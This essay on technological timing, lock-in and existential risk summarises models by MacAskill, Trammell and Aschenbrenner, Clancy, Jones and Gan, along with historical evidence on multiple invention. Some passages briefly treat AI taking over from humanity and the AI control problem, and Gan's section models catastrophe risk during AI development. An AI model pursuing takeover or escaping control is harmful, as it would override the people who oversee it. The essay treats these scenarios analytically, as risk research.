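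Rulers might also stop dying, either because medicine ends ageing or because they leave digital copies of themselves. MacAskill imagines Stalin filling the Politburo, the police and the army with his copies. Even mortal rulers could choose their successors' values if most new minds were AIs whose preferences people designed. A dictatorship wouldn't need to spy on citizens it had designed to be content. People could also modify themselves, and a zealot might make himself permanently unable to doubt his religion.

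Other developments would reduce disruption from outside. Once a civilization has discovered nearly everything it can, new inventions no longer upset the political order. A world government has no foreign rivals. If power remains divided but defence is much easier than attack, each state can keep what it has. The largest example could be space settlement. If nobody can take a star system from its first settlers, the groups that are strongest when settlement begins could keep most of the resources indefinitely, without harming anyone.

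### The first holder of a decisive technology

A ruler's very long control may begin with ordinary short-term control. Suppose a government is secure for ten years and uses that time to secure the next twenty, then the next forty, and so on. Forethought calls this "lock-in escape velocity". If the government has a 90% chance of getting through each stage, its chance of getting through all seventeen stages needed to pass a million years is about 17%. If it also learns from experience, so that its chance of failure halves with each new stage, its chance of lasting forever is about 81%.

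A small lead could be enough to start this if progress keeps accelerating. When two countries both double their capabilities every year and one is a month ahead, the leader is always about 6% more capable. But suppose each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so that in theory each country's capability would become infinite on some date. When the follower is two years from its date, the leader is only about 4% more capable. When the follower is two months away, the leader is twice as capable, and a few weeks later it is more than ten times as capable.

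Real growth would level off before then, and the follower would reach the same level a month after the leader, but by that time the leader might have disarmed it. MacAskill expects an explosion in AI capabilities to make one country or alliance far more powerful than the others, and he thinks the leader would then probably try to protect its position. In his essay, he argues from plausibility and from historical examples of rulers who suppressed their opponents, mostly without anything like these tools. He also assumes that developers can solve the control problem by making AGI reliably pursue a chosen goal.

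If he is right, the date a technology arrives can affect the final outcome, even if the same technologies are eventually developed either way. Elections, successions and changes in moral opinion don't necessarily speed up when research does. Bringing the tools of permanent control forward by twenty years could therefore put them in the hands of different rulers, whose values would then persist. For example, Stalin could have used these tools if they had arrived in 1950, but not if they had arrived in 1960, because he died in 1953.

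### Would good civilizations converge?

Bostrom gave a reason to worry less about such differences in a reply that Beckstead printed beneath his own post (Beckstead (2013), in *A proposed adjustment to the astronomical waste argument*). He noted that permanent lock-in to a radically inferior state already counts as an existential catastrophe. In other cases, he suggested that many civilizations that start out good enough might move ever closer to the best possible path. For example, a free and curious civilization might start with the wrong constitution or a mistaken morality and gradually correct both.

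The difference between such civilizations would then resemble a delay. Suppose an inferior start makes each year worth 10% less at first, and the shortfall halves every 10,000 years. The total loss is equivalent to about 1,440 years at full value, however long the future lasts. In a million-year future, that is about 0.14% of the total. If the shortfall stayed at 10%, the loss over the same period would be equivalent to 100,000 years.

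Several things could make civilizations converge. They would face the same physics and eventually have much the same technology. People with time to reflect might discover the same moral truths, if there are any. Groups with different values might not need to agree, because they could trade. If one group cares about distant galaxies and another about life on Earth, each can have most of what it wants. And if many different futures are nearly as good as the best one, a civilization doesn't have to aim precisely to reach one.

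In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) thinks the best futures are a narrow target and that people are unlikely to converge on it by default, even if they avoid catastrophe. In his illustration, humanity has an 80% chance of surviving this century, and the expected future, if it survives, is only 10% as good as the best feasible one. Guaranteeing survival would then add 2% of the best future's value, while making every surviving future ideal would add 72%. If surviving civilizations instead reached 90% of the best future's value on their own, the same two improvements would add 18% and 8%. Which improvement adds more therefore depends largely on how far one expects surviving civilizations to converge on the best futures.

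Beckstead accepted that the more confident one is in convergence, the more sense it makes to concentrate on existential risk. But he thought that without high confidence, one can't conclude from the enormous size of the future that preventing catastrophe is better than every other way of improving the trajectory. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* goes further and argues that many other interventions rival preventing catastrophe in expected value.

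MacAskill also argues against people who think they can't predict what makes a surviving civilization better. If AI took over from humanity, it would probably build its own civilization, so anyone who considers that a long-run disaster is already judging one civilization to be worse than another. It is then hard to see why nobody could judge between two human-led futures. One might reply that human societies are much more alike than humans and AIs are, and so more likely to converge.

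### What makes a lead wash out

Convergence can also happen without wisdom, if the leader's success helps its rivals. In a variation on Pólya's urn, each draw adds 1,000 balls of the drawn colour and one of the other. Pemantle reports that the two colours still end up with equal shares. The single ball of the other colour favours whichever colour is behind, and over enough draws nothing offsets this effect. Something similar happens when every petrol car sold helps to pay for roads that electric cars can use.

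But a lead that would disappear over enough draws can still outlast the market, because that many draws may never happen in practice. After the early draws, halving the leader's remaining advantage in share requires the total number of draws to grow by a factor of about 10¹⁵⁰. If people instead add nine balls of the colour drawn and one of the other, a factor of 32 is enough. The urns with a weight of *k*^β have the same problem when β is just below 1. At β = 0.9, for example, halving the gap requires the total to grow by a factor of about a thousand.

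A better technology can overtake an early leader, but sometimes only slowly. In Pólya's urn, suppose that each user of the latecomer is 10% more likely to attract the next adopter than each user of the leader. The latecomer eventually takes nearly the whole market, but if it starts with one user to the leader's five, it typically draws level only after the leader has grown about ten million-fold. If each of its users is instead twice as likely to attract the next adopter, the leader grows only about fivefold before the latecomer catches up. If β is above 1, the inferior technology may keep the market for good, since Gottfried and Grosskinsky find that which technology becomes the monopolist is still random even when some are more attractive than others.

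Increasing returns can also run out. Arthur notes that two competing technologies can share the market if both stop improving with use, and that technologies with diminishing returns normally do share it. Converters also weaken the leader, because people who can use its files or tracks with another technology lose little by choosing that technology. Policy can encourage all of this, and doing so is easiest before most people have chosen.

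A political lead is harder to remove because the leader can block attempts to correct it. The lead would disappear if rivals copied the decisive technology before anyone could exploit it, or if power stayed divided and people could still argue, defect and replace their rulers. MacAskill lists explicitly temporary commitments among the ways to keep options open. A charter that expires after ten years would keep options open only if the people who gained power under it could not renew it without others' consent.

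## Faster progress and the time spent exposed to danger

A uniform speed-up can shorten the time people live with a danger before the protection arrives, even though it cannot change which of two technologies arrives first. Whether this makes people safer depends on the kind of risk. People who live below a cracked dam face some risk every year, so moving out sooner makes them safer. Bostrom calls this a state risk, because it grows with the time people spend in a dangerous condition. Demolishing the dam carries a risk only on the day engineers do it, and choosing an earlier day does not reduce that risk. Bostrom calls this a step risk, and economists call it a transition risk.

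Many technologies carry both transition risks and state risks. A new pathogen may escape during the experiment that creates it, which is a transition risk. If it doesn't, there is still a state risk, because terrorists may use it at any time until somebody develops a vaccine.

### Adding a yearly danger to the two-technology model

In the earlier model, the dangerous technology arrives at a rate of 4% a year and the protective one at 2%, so the danger comes first two-thirds of the time. Suppose that each year with the danger and without the protection now brings a 1% chance of catastrophe. Once the danger has arrived, either a catastrophe happens, at 1% a year, or the protection arrives, at 2% a year. The catastrophe happens first with probability 1/(1 + 2), or 1/3, and its overall chance is

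2/3 × 1/3 = 2/9, or about 22%.

If all research runs twice as fast, the danger still comes first two-thirds of the time. But the protection then follows after 25 years on average instead of 50, and the catastrophe beats it with probability 1/(1 + 4), or 1/5. The overall chance falls to

2/3 × 1/5 = 2/15, or about 13%.

Doubling the pace has cut the risk by 40% without changing the order of events. Now suppose instead that the whole risk comes at the moment of arrival. An unprotected arrival causes a catastrophe a third of the time, and otherwise people are safe. The overall chance of catastrophe is again 22%, but now it is the same at any pace.

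| Change | Catastrophe, if the risk is 1% a year | Catastrophe, if the risk comes once, on arrival |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 22% |
| Both rates doubled | 13% | 22% |
| Both rates halved | 33% | 22% |
| Only the protective rate doubled | 10% | 17% |
| Only the dangerous rate halved | 17% | 17% |
| Only the dangerous rate doubled | 27% | 27% |

Doubling both rates lowers the chance of catastrophe only in the long run, because faster research also brings the danger sooner. After 20 years, the chance that a catastrophe has already happened is 5.8% at the doubled pace and 4.5% at the original pace. The doubled pace becomes the safer one after about 36 years.

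The benefit also disappears if the yearly risk grows along with the pace of research. If faster research doubles the number of people able to misuse the technology, the yearly risk might rise to 2%, and the overall chance of catastrophe would return to 22%. If the yearly risk tripled, the overall chance would be 29%.

An advancement, meaning a one-off jump in progress, reduces exposure to danger less than a rate increase does. If it happens before the danger exists, it does not change how long the exposure lasts. It removes only the risk of the years it skips, so its value for survival depends on how dangerous those years would have been.

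### The dangers people already live with

Nuclear weapons already exist, so skipping a year now would remove some risk of nuclear war. Beckstead illustrates this with a rough calculation. He gives each of three steps a 1% chance: that major nuclear powers go to war in the next century, that their war turns into a large nuclear one, and that a large nuclear war kills everybody. If people got through this period of development in 99 years instead of 100, the first of these chances might fall by 1% of its value. The chance of extinction would then fall by

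1% × 1% × 1% × 1% = 10⁻⁸,

or one in 100 million. Beckstead puts the expected length of humanity's future at ten billion years or more, so this small improvement is worth 100 expected years of civilization.

He accepts that someone else might do a similar calculation and find that the speed-up results in a loss of 100 expected years, but he thinks the effects on survival are unlikely to cancel out. His calculation is therefore better evidence that the effect could be large than that it is good.

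Its result also depends heavily on the ten billion years. In Ord's example of a million-year future worth 80 million units, the same improvement in survival adds only 0.8 units, compared with 99 for a one-year advancement with an exogenous end. On the other hand, Beckstead's figures imply a one-in-a-million chance that nuclear war causes extinction in a century, which is low. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024), an economics paper, uses a risk of about 0.1% a year for all human-made dangers, to match a number from the economist Nicholas Stern. Nobody has measured either figure, but at 0.1% a year, skipping a year would improve survival 100,000 times as much as Beckstead calculates.

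The risk from natural dangers is easier to bound, because humans have lived with them for a long time. If the yearly risk of natural extinction were one in 10,000, a species would have only about two chances in a billion of lasting 200,000 years, roughly the age of *Homo sapiens*. Humanity's record is somewhat biased, because we could not study it if we had gone extinct, but the survival of other mammals provides a check. Trammell and Aschenbrenner report that Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) used the history of large natural catastrophes and how long other mammal species typically survive to put humanity's natural risk of extinction below one in 870,000 a year.

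The risk from nature is at most about one in 8,700 per century. If an advancement brought complete protection from nature one year sooner, it would improve the chance of survival by at most a little over one in a million, which is worth about 92 units in Ord's example. This is nearly as much as the 99 units from arriving early. But the risk of 0.1% a year from human activity is 870 times as large, so if a speed-up increased that risk even slightly, the harm would outweigh the benefit.

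Natural risk is a good reason not to stay at the present level of technology forever. At the upper bound, a million years without protection would carry a 68% chance of extinction, but a century's delay would add only about 0.01%. The asteroid risk is smaller still. Beckstead cites an estimate of about a one-in-a-million chance per century that an asteroid ten kilometres across hits the Earth, and astronomers have since found most of the large asteroids that come near it.

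### Moving along a path of technology

Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that speeding up technology usually improves the chance of long-run survival or leaves it unchanged. In their simplest model, the yearly risk of existential catastrophe, δ, depends only on the level of technology, *A*. Cumulative risk, *X*, is the yearly risk summed over all time, and the chance of never having a catastrophe is e^(−*X*). If the risk is 0.1% a year for a century and then disappears, *X* is 0.1 and the chance of survival is about 90%. If people pass through the same levels of technology in 50 years, *X* is 0.05 and the chance is about 95%.

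The same sum can run over levels of technology instead of years:

*X* = ∫ δ(*A*) / *Ȧ* d*A*,

where *Ȧ* is the speed at which technology improves when it is at level *A*. A higher speed makes the contribution of each level smaller. So if the danger eventually falls fast enough for *X* to be finite, any uniform speed-up improves the chance of survival, even one that brings more dangerous technology sooner. If *X* is infinite, a catastrophe is certain to happen eventually, and going faster cannot make it more certain.

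In this model, stopping progress eventually leads to catastrophe, because the yearly risk then stays at its present level forever. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a disaster that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The yearly risk may well have been lower then, but people would have to repeat the nuclear standoffs and the rest of the century. If the world were set back often enough, one of the repeats would presumably end in catastrophe.

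Even when a catastrophe is certain, people still care about when it happens. Suppose the yearly risk is 0.01% at the present level of technology and will be 0.1% forever at a more advanced one. Civilization would last 10,000 years on average at the present level and 1,000 years at the advanced one. The chance of lasting forever is zero either way, but hurrying to the advanced level would bring the end thousands of years sooner on average, which makes the end endogenous in Ord's terms. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that faster growth can shorten civilization's life expectancy in such cases.

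The argument also requires everything that affects the risk to speed up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which it doesn't. The yearly risk is *A*, the level of technology, multiplied by *x*, which measures how little protection people have. After *t* years, *x* has fallen to (1 + *t*)⁻², however fast technology advances. Faster technological growth therefore lowers the chance of survival, because it raises *A* without improving protection any sooner. If technology stayed at a constant level of 1, cumulative risk would be 1 and the chance of survival 37%. If it grew as the square root of 1 + *t*, the chance would be 14%. If it grew in proportion to 1 + *t*, or faster, catastrophe would be certain.

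### Paying for safety

So far the model gives no reason to expect the danger to fall. Trammell and Aschenbrenner find one in what people do as they get richer. In the second version of their model, people consume a fraction *x* of what their technology would let them consume, and give up the rest for safety. They may spend it on measures such as detecting pandemics early, or forgo it by banning risky kinds of production. The yearly risk is

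δ = δ̄ *A*^α *x*^β,

where δ̄ is a constant. In their simulation α is 1 and β is 2. If technology doubles and people consume all the extra output, the risk doubles. If they keep their consumption where it was and put all the extra output into safety, *x* halves and the risk halves too.

How much people want to spend on safety depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. When γ is 1.5, as in the simulation, doubling someone's consumption reduces the value of another dollar to them by about 65%. Rich people therefore lose little by consuming a bit less, and they have more to lose by dying. At first people spend nothing on safety, and the risk rises with technology. As they get richer, they spend more and more on safety, and the risk falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this an existential risk Kuznets curve, after the similar rise and fall of pollution as a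 country gets richer.

Their simulation starts in 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible. Technology grows by 2% a year, and people discount the future at 2% a year, so they care little about anything centuries later. The yearly risk is about 0.1% today and peaks roughly 25 years from now. The chance of surviving from today onward is about 65%, and a sudden ten-year leap in technology would raise it by about 0.7 percentage points.

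A one-year leap would therefore raise the chance of survival by nearly 0.07 percentage points, a relative improvement of about 0.1%. In Ord's example, that improvement is worth about 80,000 units, compared with 99 units from reaching the same future early. If the simulation is even roughly right, the effect on survival accounts for almost all of a speed-up's long-run value.

Faster growth also helps because people who expect a richer future have more reason to protect it, so they start spending on safety sooner. But growth that slows down too much can make catastrophe certain. With the simulation's parameters, if technology grew as a power of time instead of exponentially, survival would be possible only if the exponent were greater than five.

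In the model, the yearly risk falls by only 0.4% a year in the long run, and to achieve this people reduce the fraction of their potential income that they consume by about 1.2% a year. After two centuries at that rate, they would consume about 9% of it. They would still be getting richer, at about 0.8% a year, but it is hard to think of any society that has given up so much of its potential income to prevent disasters that have never happened.

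Some evidence suggests that rich countries spend proportionally more on safety. Clancy (2023), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, lists a rising share of research devoted to health, a large rise in health spending, and a sharp increase since 1970 in the cost of complying with health, safety and environmental rules. Most of this spending protects the people who pay for it, or their neighbours, rather than all future generations. Ord estimated that the world spent only about $100 million on reducing existential risk in 2020. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think this figure greatly understates what people sacrifice to reduce that risk, because it leaves out the cost of regulation and of work that also prevents smaller disasters.

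The assumption that policy is optimal is probably the weakest part of the argument. Trammell and Aschenbrenner note that others consider the actual response to existential risk far from optimal, even by the standards of people who discount the future. They answer that slowing technology reduces cumulative risk only if the policy failure is severe and lasting enough to outweigh the benefit of getting rich sooner. That may be true, but arms races can produce such failures. In *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a forum discussion of an early draft, one commenter objected that fear of being conquered can make countries build dangerous weapons however rich they are. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) considers an AI that runs the economy with values fixed before anybody realised that growth was adding to the risk. Such an AI might underestimate the danger and never take the precautions.

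According to a forum *Summary* of his paper, the philosopher David Thorstad also objected that the early draft treated consumption as the source of the risk, when the most worrying risks plausibly come from technology itself. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think their current model avoids this criticism, since the risk now rises directly with technology. But the model still assumes that people can always reduce the risk by consuming less. That assumption suits a factory, whose owners can install filters, better than a weapon that a small group can make in secret. If cutting consumption did less to reduce the risk, with β no greater than α, no path in the model would lead to survival unless consumption fell to zero. Aschenbrenner was optimistic about growth in his 2020 draft, but even there he allowed that a catastrophe might be impossible to avert if economic growth greatly increased the danger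 and returns to research diminished rapidly.

### When the danger comes from the step itself

Trammell and Aschenbrenner also model transition risk, assuming that the yearly risk is proportional to the speed of technological progress raised to a power, ζ. Doubling the pace then multiplies the yearly risk by 2^ζ, but people spend half as long at each level of technology. If ζ is 1, the two effects cancel, as in the arrival column of the table above. If ζ is 2, the yearly risk quadruples and the total risk doubles. If ζ is 1/2, the total risk falls by about 29%. Experiments might be more dangerous when many happen at once, because accidents interact or inspectors can't keep up, and then ζ would be greater than 1.

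Faster progress can lower state risk while raising transition risk. Suppose passing through some stage at today's pace carries a state risk of 4% and a transition risk of 1%, and that ζ is 2. At *m* times today's pace, the total risk is roughly 4/*m* + *m* percent. It is 5% at today's pace, 4% at twice that pace, and 5% at four times that pace. If the state risk is instead 1% and the transition risk 4%, the safest pace is half of today's.

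Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude in a revised version of their paper that the pace that minimises risk is typically positive and may easily be high. This rules out stopping forever while some state risk remains, but the pace that minimises risk may still be slower than the present one, as it is in the example with the larger transition risk. Whether to go faster than today depends on how large the state and transition risks are. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business commentary on the revised paper, nevertheless takes the result as a case against slowing down and tells executives that people outrun risk by accelerating.

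Spending on safety can also change the answer here. With the simulation's β and γ, once people are already paying for safety, a brief doubling of the pace at ζ = 2 would reduce the risk at the technology levels crossed during the speed-up by about a third instead of doubling it. Faster progress makes people more cautious, and the same safety spending protects them from every experiment under way. For example, monitoring wastewater for new diseases costs the same whether one laboratory or ten might have a leak, although some other measures, such as protective equipment, must be bought for each laboratory. Trammell and Aschenbrenner admit that their formula exaggerates this advantage and conclude only that the effect of speed on transition risk is ambiguous.

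### How much danger is growth worth?

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), the economist Charles Jones asks how long a society should keep using AI that makes it richer but might cause its extinction, if it can stop at any time. Suppose AI raises consumption by 10% a year and carries a 1% yearly risk of extinction, and people at first value a year of life at six times a year's consumption. Another year of AI is worth the risk as long as the 10% gain matters more to them than a 1% chance of losing everything. They should stop once the value they place on a year of life reaches ten times a year's consumption.

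If γ is 1, they reach that point after 40 years, when they are about 55 times as rich and have run a 33% risk of extinction. If γ is 2, they stop after about four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have run a risk of about 4%. So the amount of danger people should accept depends heavily on how much they would enjoy being very rich.

In Jones's models, the pace of growth doesn't change the total risk people accept. If growth and risk both doubled, to 20% and 2% a year, people would stop at the same level of wealth, with the same total risk, in half the time. Trammell and Aschenbrenner classify these models as transition risk with ζ equal to 1. They also object that work of this kind treats stopping as perfectly safe. If people already face a state risk, stopping leaves them exposed to it, and some of the growth that Jones counts as dangerous might have ended that risk.

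Clancy estimates what a year of science is worth when it may also help terrorists. In the May 2024 version of his report, he compares the world as it is with one in which science stops for a year. With the pause, a "time of perils", in which small groups can engineer deadly pandemics, starts a year later. He first imagines a parent deciding on behalf of a child and a grandchild. If the perils add *d* to everybody's yearly chance of dying, the extra year of peril reduces welfare by 2*d* lifetimes. The year of science gives the grandchild a higher income, worth 0.125% of a lifetime's welfare, and a longer life, worth 0.261%. The harm and the benefits are equal when *d* is about 0.2%. In his preferred, more detailed model, they are equal at 0.12%.

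To estimate *d*, Clancy uses a forecasting tournament with 170 participants, about half of them subject experts and half superforecasters (people with a good record on short-term questions). He derives values between 0.002% and 0.04%, well below the break-even point. So if a catastrophe cannot end civilization, the benefits of faster science far outweigh the harms. He estimates that an average dollar spent on science does about 70 times as much good as a dollar given to someone who earns $50,000 a year.

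The possibility of extinction changes this. The experts' forecasts imply a yearly extinction risk 140 times as high as the superforecasters'. In one version of the model, if the experts are right, accelerating science is a mistake for anyone who values the future at more than 100 years of present welfare. If that threshold is inversely proportional to the risk, it would be about 14,000 years on the superforecasters' figures. Clancy leans towards the superforecasters and regards 14,000 years as a very high value to put on the future. But Beckstead and Ord consider far longer futures, and on their numbers even the superforecasters' lower forecasts would count against accelerating science.

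Clancy disagrees with Trammell and Aschenbrenner largely because they make different assumptions about how the danger ends. In Clancy's basic model, faster science starts the time of perils sooner but doesn't end it sooner, so starting it a year earlier adds a year of exposure. In his example of how this could happen, a philanthropist's grants help academic biologists make a new weapon possible sooner, but the defence comes from AI companies whose schedule the grants don't affect. If the same science also produced the defence, a speed-up could shorten the time of perils instead.

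The tournament gives weak evidence that the perils end. The experts' forecasts imply that the yearly chance of an engineered pathogen killing more than 1% of humanity is 0.18% before 2030, 0.35% between 2030 and 2050, and 0.05% afterwards. But only 14 of the experts specialised in biosecurity, and Clancy notes that most of the changes between periods are much smaller than the disagreement among forecasters.

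### Preparation that takes time

A critic of haste can accept the mathematics of state risk and still object that safety work takes calendar time. A better laboratory can't shorten a trial that has to follow patients for ten years. If a dangerous technology arrives sooner, people have less time to prepare, so the transition risk is higher. Going slowly also gives people a chance to learn how dangerous a technology is, which is the main argument for speed limits in *Technology Speed Limits*.

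The two-technology model can include both the shorter exposure and the lost preparation time that come with faster progress. Suppose that if the dangerous technology arrives before the protective one, there is a 10% chance of immediate catastrophe, followed by a 1% risk each year until protection arrives. The overall chance of catastrophe is then about 27%. If both technologies arrive at twice the rate and the immediate risk stays at 10%, the overall chance falls to about 19%. But if having less time to prepare raises the immediate risk to 25%, the overall chance returns to 27%, and any higher immediate risk makes the speed-up harmful on balance.

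*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models this for a laboratory developing advanced AI. In the model, slowing down adds months of state risk and reduces the transition risk only if researchers use those months to learn how to make the systems safer. What they learn lowers the danger of every later system. In Gan's main scenario, safety researchers using all of the laboratory's computing power would need 2.9 months to halve the danger. Keeping the final system's monthly risk below the limit Gan considers would take nearly six halvings, or about 17 months, almost as long as the 18 months the laboratory would need to finish development at full speed.

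In that scenario, going at full speed carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. The chance falls to 8% if the laboratory first works only on safety, then follows its original development path and uses its spare computing power for more safety research. This holds even if safety research is only about as productive as needed to keep the plan within both the risk limit and a maximum delay of 12 months. The 75% is an assumption from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan stresses that nobody has measured how much protection safety research provides. If it provides very little, the extra months mostly add to the time spent exposed to danger.

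## What history shows about timing, order and lasting effects

Historians cannot observe what would have happened without a particular invention, so they have to infer how often an invention changed only when a development happened. Ord's test is whether the development would have come later anyway. If so, the invention was an advancement, however large the change looked at the time.

Ord also asks whether other kinds of improvement last. A scientific discovery may make every later year slightly better, but usually someone else would have made it later, so the gain lasts only until then. The same applies to improving moral values, unless something is about to make people's values permanent. Saving a species or a work of art is more likely to have a lasting effect, because nobody can bring it back once it is gone.

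### Inventions with rivals

Alexander Graham Bell filed his telephone patent on 14 February 1876, a few hours before Elisha Gray submitted a competing design. If Bell had not filed that day, the world would very likely still have had telephones before long.

*Are Inventions Inevitable?* (Ogburn and Thomas, 1922) lists 148 inventions and discoveries that several people made independently at about the same time. Kelly (2010) quotes its examples of the steamboat, which had five claimants, and the electric railway, which had at least six. "Given the railroad and electric motors," Ogburn and Thomas asked, "is not the electric railroad inevitable?" By 1961, the sociologist Robert Merton had found 261 cases. He also noticed that different people had been independently identifying this pattern since the early nineteenth century.

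Bell and Gray knew the same physics and could buy the same wire. Their close race suggests that the telephone was due once people had those things, but it is weak evidence about whether the physics itself had to arrive when it did. The independent origins of agriculture are better evidence, because the first farmers in Mexico and the Middle East had no contact with each other.

*Progression of the Inevitable*, an essay by Kelly, makes the stronger claim that ancient technologies on different continents converged on a set sequence despite little or no communication between them. This is plausible where one technology depends on another. But a common sequence over thousands of years is weak evidence about the order of two technologies due within five years of each other, such as a weapon and the defence against it.

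Ord leaves some cases open. Scholars still argue about whether the industrial revolution would have happened at all if it hadn't started the way it did. The phonetic alphabet, whose main effect may have been to speed up progress, was invented only once. This might mean that it was a lucky accident, or that people who could borrow an alphabet from their neighbours had no reason to invent another.

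### What the lists leave out

A list of multiple discoveries can't show how common they are, because its compilers looked for discoveries that more than one person had made independently. Ogburn and Thomas could have filled their list whether such cases made up most of science or one discovery in a thousand. In *How common is independent discovery?*, Clancy therefore looks for studies that start from all the discoveries in a field and count how many were made independently more than once.

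Warren Hagstrom surveyed 1,947 academics in 1966, and 63% said that somebody had beaten them to a result at least once in their career. But only 1.2% said it had happened on their current project. If people were on average halfway through their projects, the risk for a whole project was about 2.5%. Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein found a similar figure for structural biology between 1999 and 2017, where about 2.9% of proteins had more than one team working on them. Biologists in this field deposit nearly every protein structure in a shared databank before publication, so a second team leaves a record even if another team publishes first.

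The figure is much lower for patents. Until 2013, the US patent office held a proceeding when two applicants claimed the same invention. It decided 1,329 such cases from 1998 to 2014, compared with roughly 6.3 million successful applications, a rate of about 0.02%. Clancy also gives a rough upper estimate of 8% for how often people reinvent something within a decade of its being patented. He relies little on this estimate because some of those applicants may have copied the earlier invention, while others who might have reinvented it probably found it and gave up.

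This last problem affects all research on rediscovery. Once a discovery is public, the people best able to make it again have read about it, so nobody can measure how long they would have taken to make it on their own.

Clancy avoids the problem by assuming that if a researcher drops an idea, the yearly chance of someone else publishing it stays the same. The table extends his calculation to the average wait.

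| Yearly chance that somebody else makes the discovery | Chance that nobody does within 20 years | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 98% | 1,000 years |
| 0.8% | 85% | 125 years |
| 2.5% | 60% | 40 years |
| 10% | 12% | 10 years |

So if an ordinary paper had never appeared, there might be less than an even chance that anyone would replace it within two decades. This is compatible with the technological completion conjecture, but it means that an advancement can be long. The assumption of a constant chance could be wrong in either direction. The chance may rise if growing knowledge makes the missed idea obvious, or fall if the field moves on and never comes back to it.

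More people look for ideas that seem important. Hill and Stein predicted how many citations each protein structure would attract, using only what scientists knew beforehand, and found that far more teams worked on the promising proteins. The most popular group of proteins in their data received almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. Clancy suggests that an important paper might face a 10% yearly chance of a rival, which would cut the average wait for one to ten years. He concludes that we are fairly sure to get the central ideas, but not the minor ones. He worries about ideas whose importance nobody sees until later, since few people are looking for them and losing one could matter a great deal.

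### Major inventions from 1800 to 1970

In *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* (2025), Brian Potter, who writes about the history of technology, tested this on about 190 famous inventions. He took them from a Wikipedia timeline of inventions with a profound and lasting effect on history. He chose them for their importance and only then looked for rivals, which avoids the main fault of the older lists.

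He found some kind of multiple effort in 105 cases, or 55%. In 72 cases, or 38%, more than one inventor succeeded or came close. For example, Frank Whittle and Hans von Ohain each built a jet engine, and the two engines ran within about a year of each other. The rate of multiple effort didn't change much over the period and was roughly the same for electrical, chemical, mechanical and medical inventions.

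The 55% probably overstates inevitability. It includes workable ideas that nobody built, such as Julius Lilienfeld's 1926 patent for something like a transistor, which he almost certainly couldn't have made with the materials of the time. It also includes serious attempts that failed. Wilhelm Ostwald tried to make ammonia with high pressure and metal catalysts before Fritz Haber and Carl Bosch succeeded, but his failure doesn't show how much longer it would have taken without them. It is also hard to establish that inventors worked independently. Thomas Hancock seems to have started work on vulcanised rubber only after he got a sample of Charles Goodyear's.

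Potter's list has a further bias that is harder to remove, because it contains only things that somebody invented. Suppose the number of successful inventors per opportunity follows a Poisson distribution, the standard one for independent rare events. If 38% of the opportunities that someone took had two or more successful inventors, the average across all opportunities, taken or not, was about 0.89. Then about 41% of equally good opportunities would have had no successful inventor during the period, and so would be missing from the list. The opportunities surely weren't all alike, so 41% isn't an estimate of the real share missed, but the calculation shows that a high rate of rivalry among known inventions is compatible with many missed ones.

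The delay between when an invention became possible and when it was made gives some idea of how long people miss things. In another essay, which the blog (Roughly) Daily quotes at length, Potter asked the AI model Claude when each invention could first have been made. For 64% of the 166 inventions it could date, the earliest plausible date was no more than 50 years before the actual one. But 30 inventions came on average more than a century late, and eight more than a thousand years late. Medical inventions had the longest delays, perhaps because testing them is so dangerous. Hanaoka Seishu, for example, blinded his wife and crippled his mother while working out the dose for a general anaesthetic.

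These dates are a language model's guesses, as Potter says, and the list leaves out anything people hadn't invented by 1970. If the guesses are roughly right, though, a typical major invention changed the date by decades at most. The waits have also become shorter. All 60 inventions made after 1900 came within 50 years of when, by Claude's estimate, they had become straightforward.

### Scientists who couldn't read each other's work

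Wars offer another way to study what happens without a particular discovery, because they keep some researchers from hearing about it. When the First World War began, journals from enemy countries took more than a year longer to arrive, and international conferences between the two sides largely stopped. The share of citations going to papers from the other side fell by 85%. Alessandro Iaria, Carlo Schwarz and Fabian Waldinger compared the titles of papers from the two camps. Before the war, titles were about as similar across the camps as within a single country. Clancy reports that they then grew less alike every year until the fighting ended. If researchers working separately always made much the same discoveries, the titles should have stayed about as similar as before.

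The Cold War lasted longer, and during it Soviet mathematicians trained by Andrei Kolmogorov built up whole fields in which Americans did much less work than the size of their profession would suggest. Persi Diaconis, a mathematician at Harvard, had been stuck on a problem for 20 years and had asked everyone in America who might know the answer. Then he asked a colleague from the Soviet Union and learned that Soviet mathematicians had done a great deal of work on such problems.

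Separate research communities can take up topics in a different order, and the difference can last for decades. But after the First World War, the two sides stopped diverging once journals circulated again, though they didn't fully converge. After the Soviet collapse, Americans began citing Soviet work much more. Clancy is unsure how much the separation mattered for mathematics as a whole, since the total number of American papers barely changed. Perhaps the most important ideas had already crossed the Iron Curtain, or both sides had found them independently.

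None of this shows whether a different order can lead to a different final state. Two communities that exchange their results can each end up with both sets, though this is easier with theorems than with political institutions. Better evidence would come from finding two groups that had stayed apart for a very long time and seeing which inventions one of them never made.

### The Celera genes

The sequencing of the human genome comes closer to an experiment, because two projects sequenced the same genes under different rules. The public Human Genome Project began in 1990 and from 1996 put its sequences online within 24 hours. Celera, a private company founded in 1998, published a draft genome in 2001 and then stopped sequencing. Until the public project reached a gene that Celera had sequenced, commercial users had to negotiate a licence for the data, but academics could use it freely for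 non-commercial research. Although everybody knew that the public project would reach all of these genes by 2003, drug companies paid $5 million to $15 million a year for earlier access.

Williams (2012), in *Intellectual property rights and innovation*, studied how these restrictions affected later research. Of 27,882 known genes, 1,682 had been under Celera's protection at some point. By 2009, these genes averaged 1.2 publications each linking them to a human trait or disease, compared with 2.1 for other genes first sequenced in the same year. About 3% of them were used in a diagnostic test, compared with 5.4% of the others.

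Those differences exaggerate the effect. The public project had targeted genes of known medical value first, such as the one for Huntington's disease, so Celera's genes were less promising to begin with. When Williams allowed for how much scientists had published on each gene before 2001, the shortfall in later research and products fell to about 20 to 30%.

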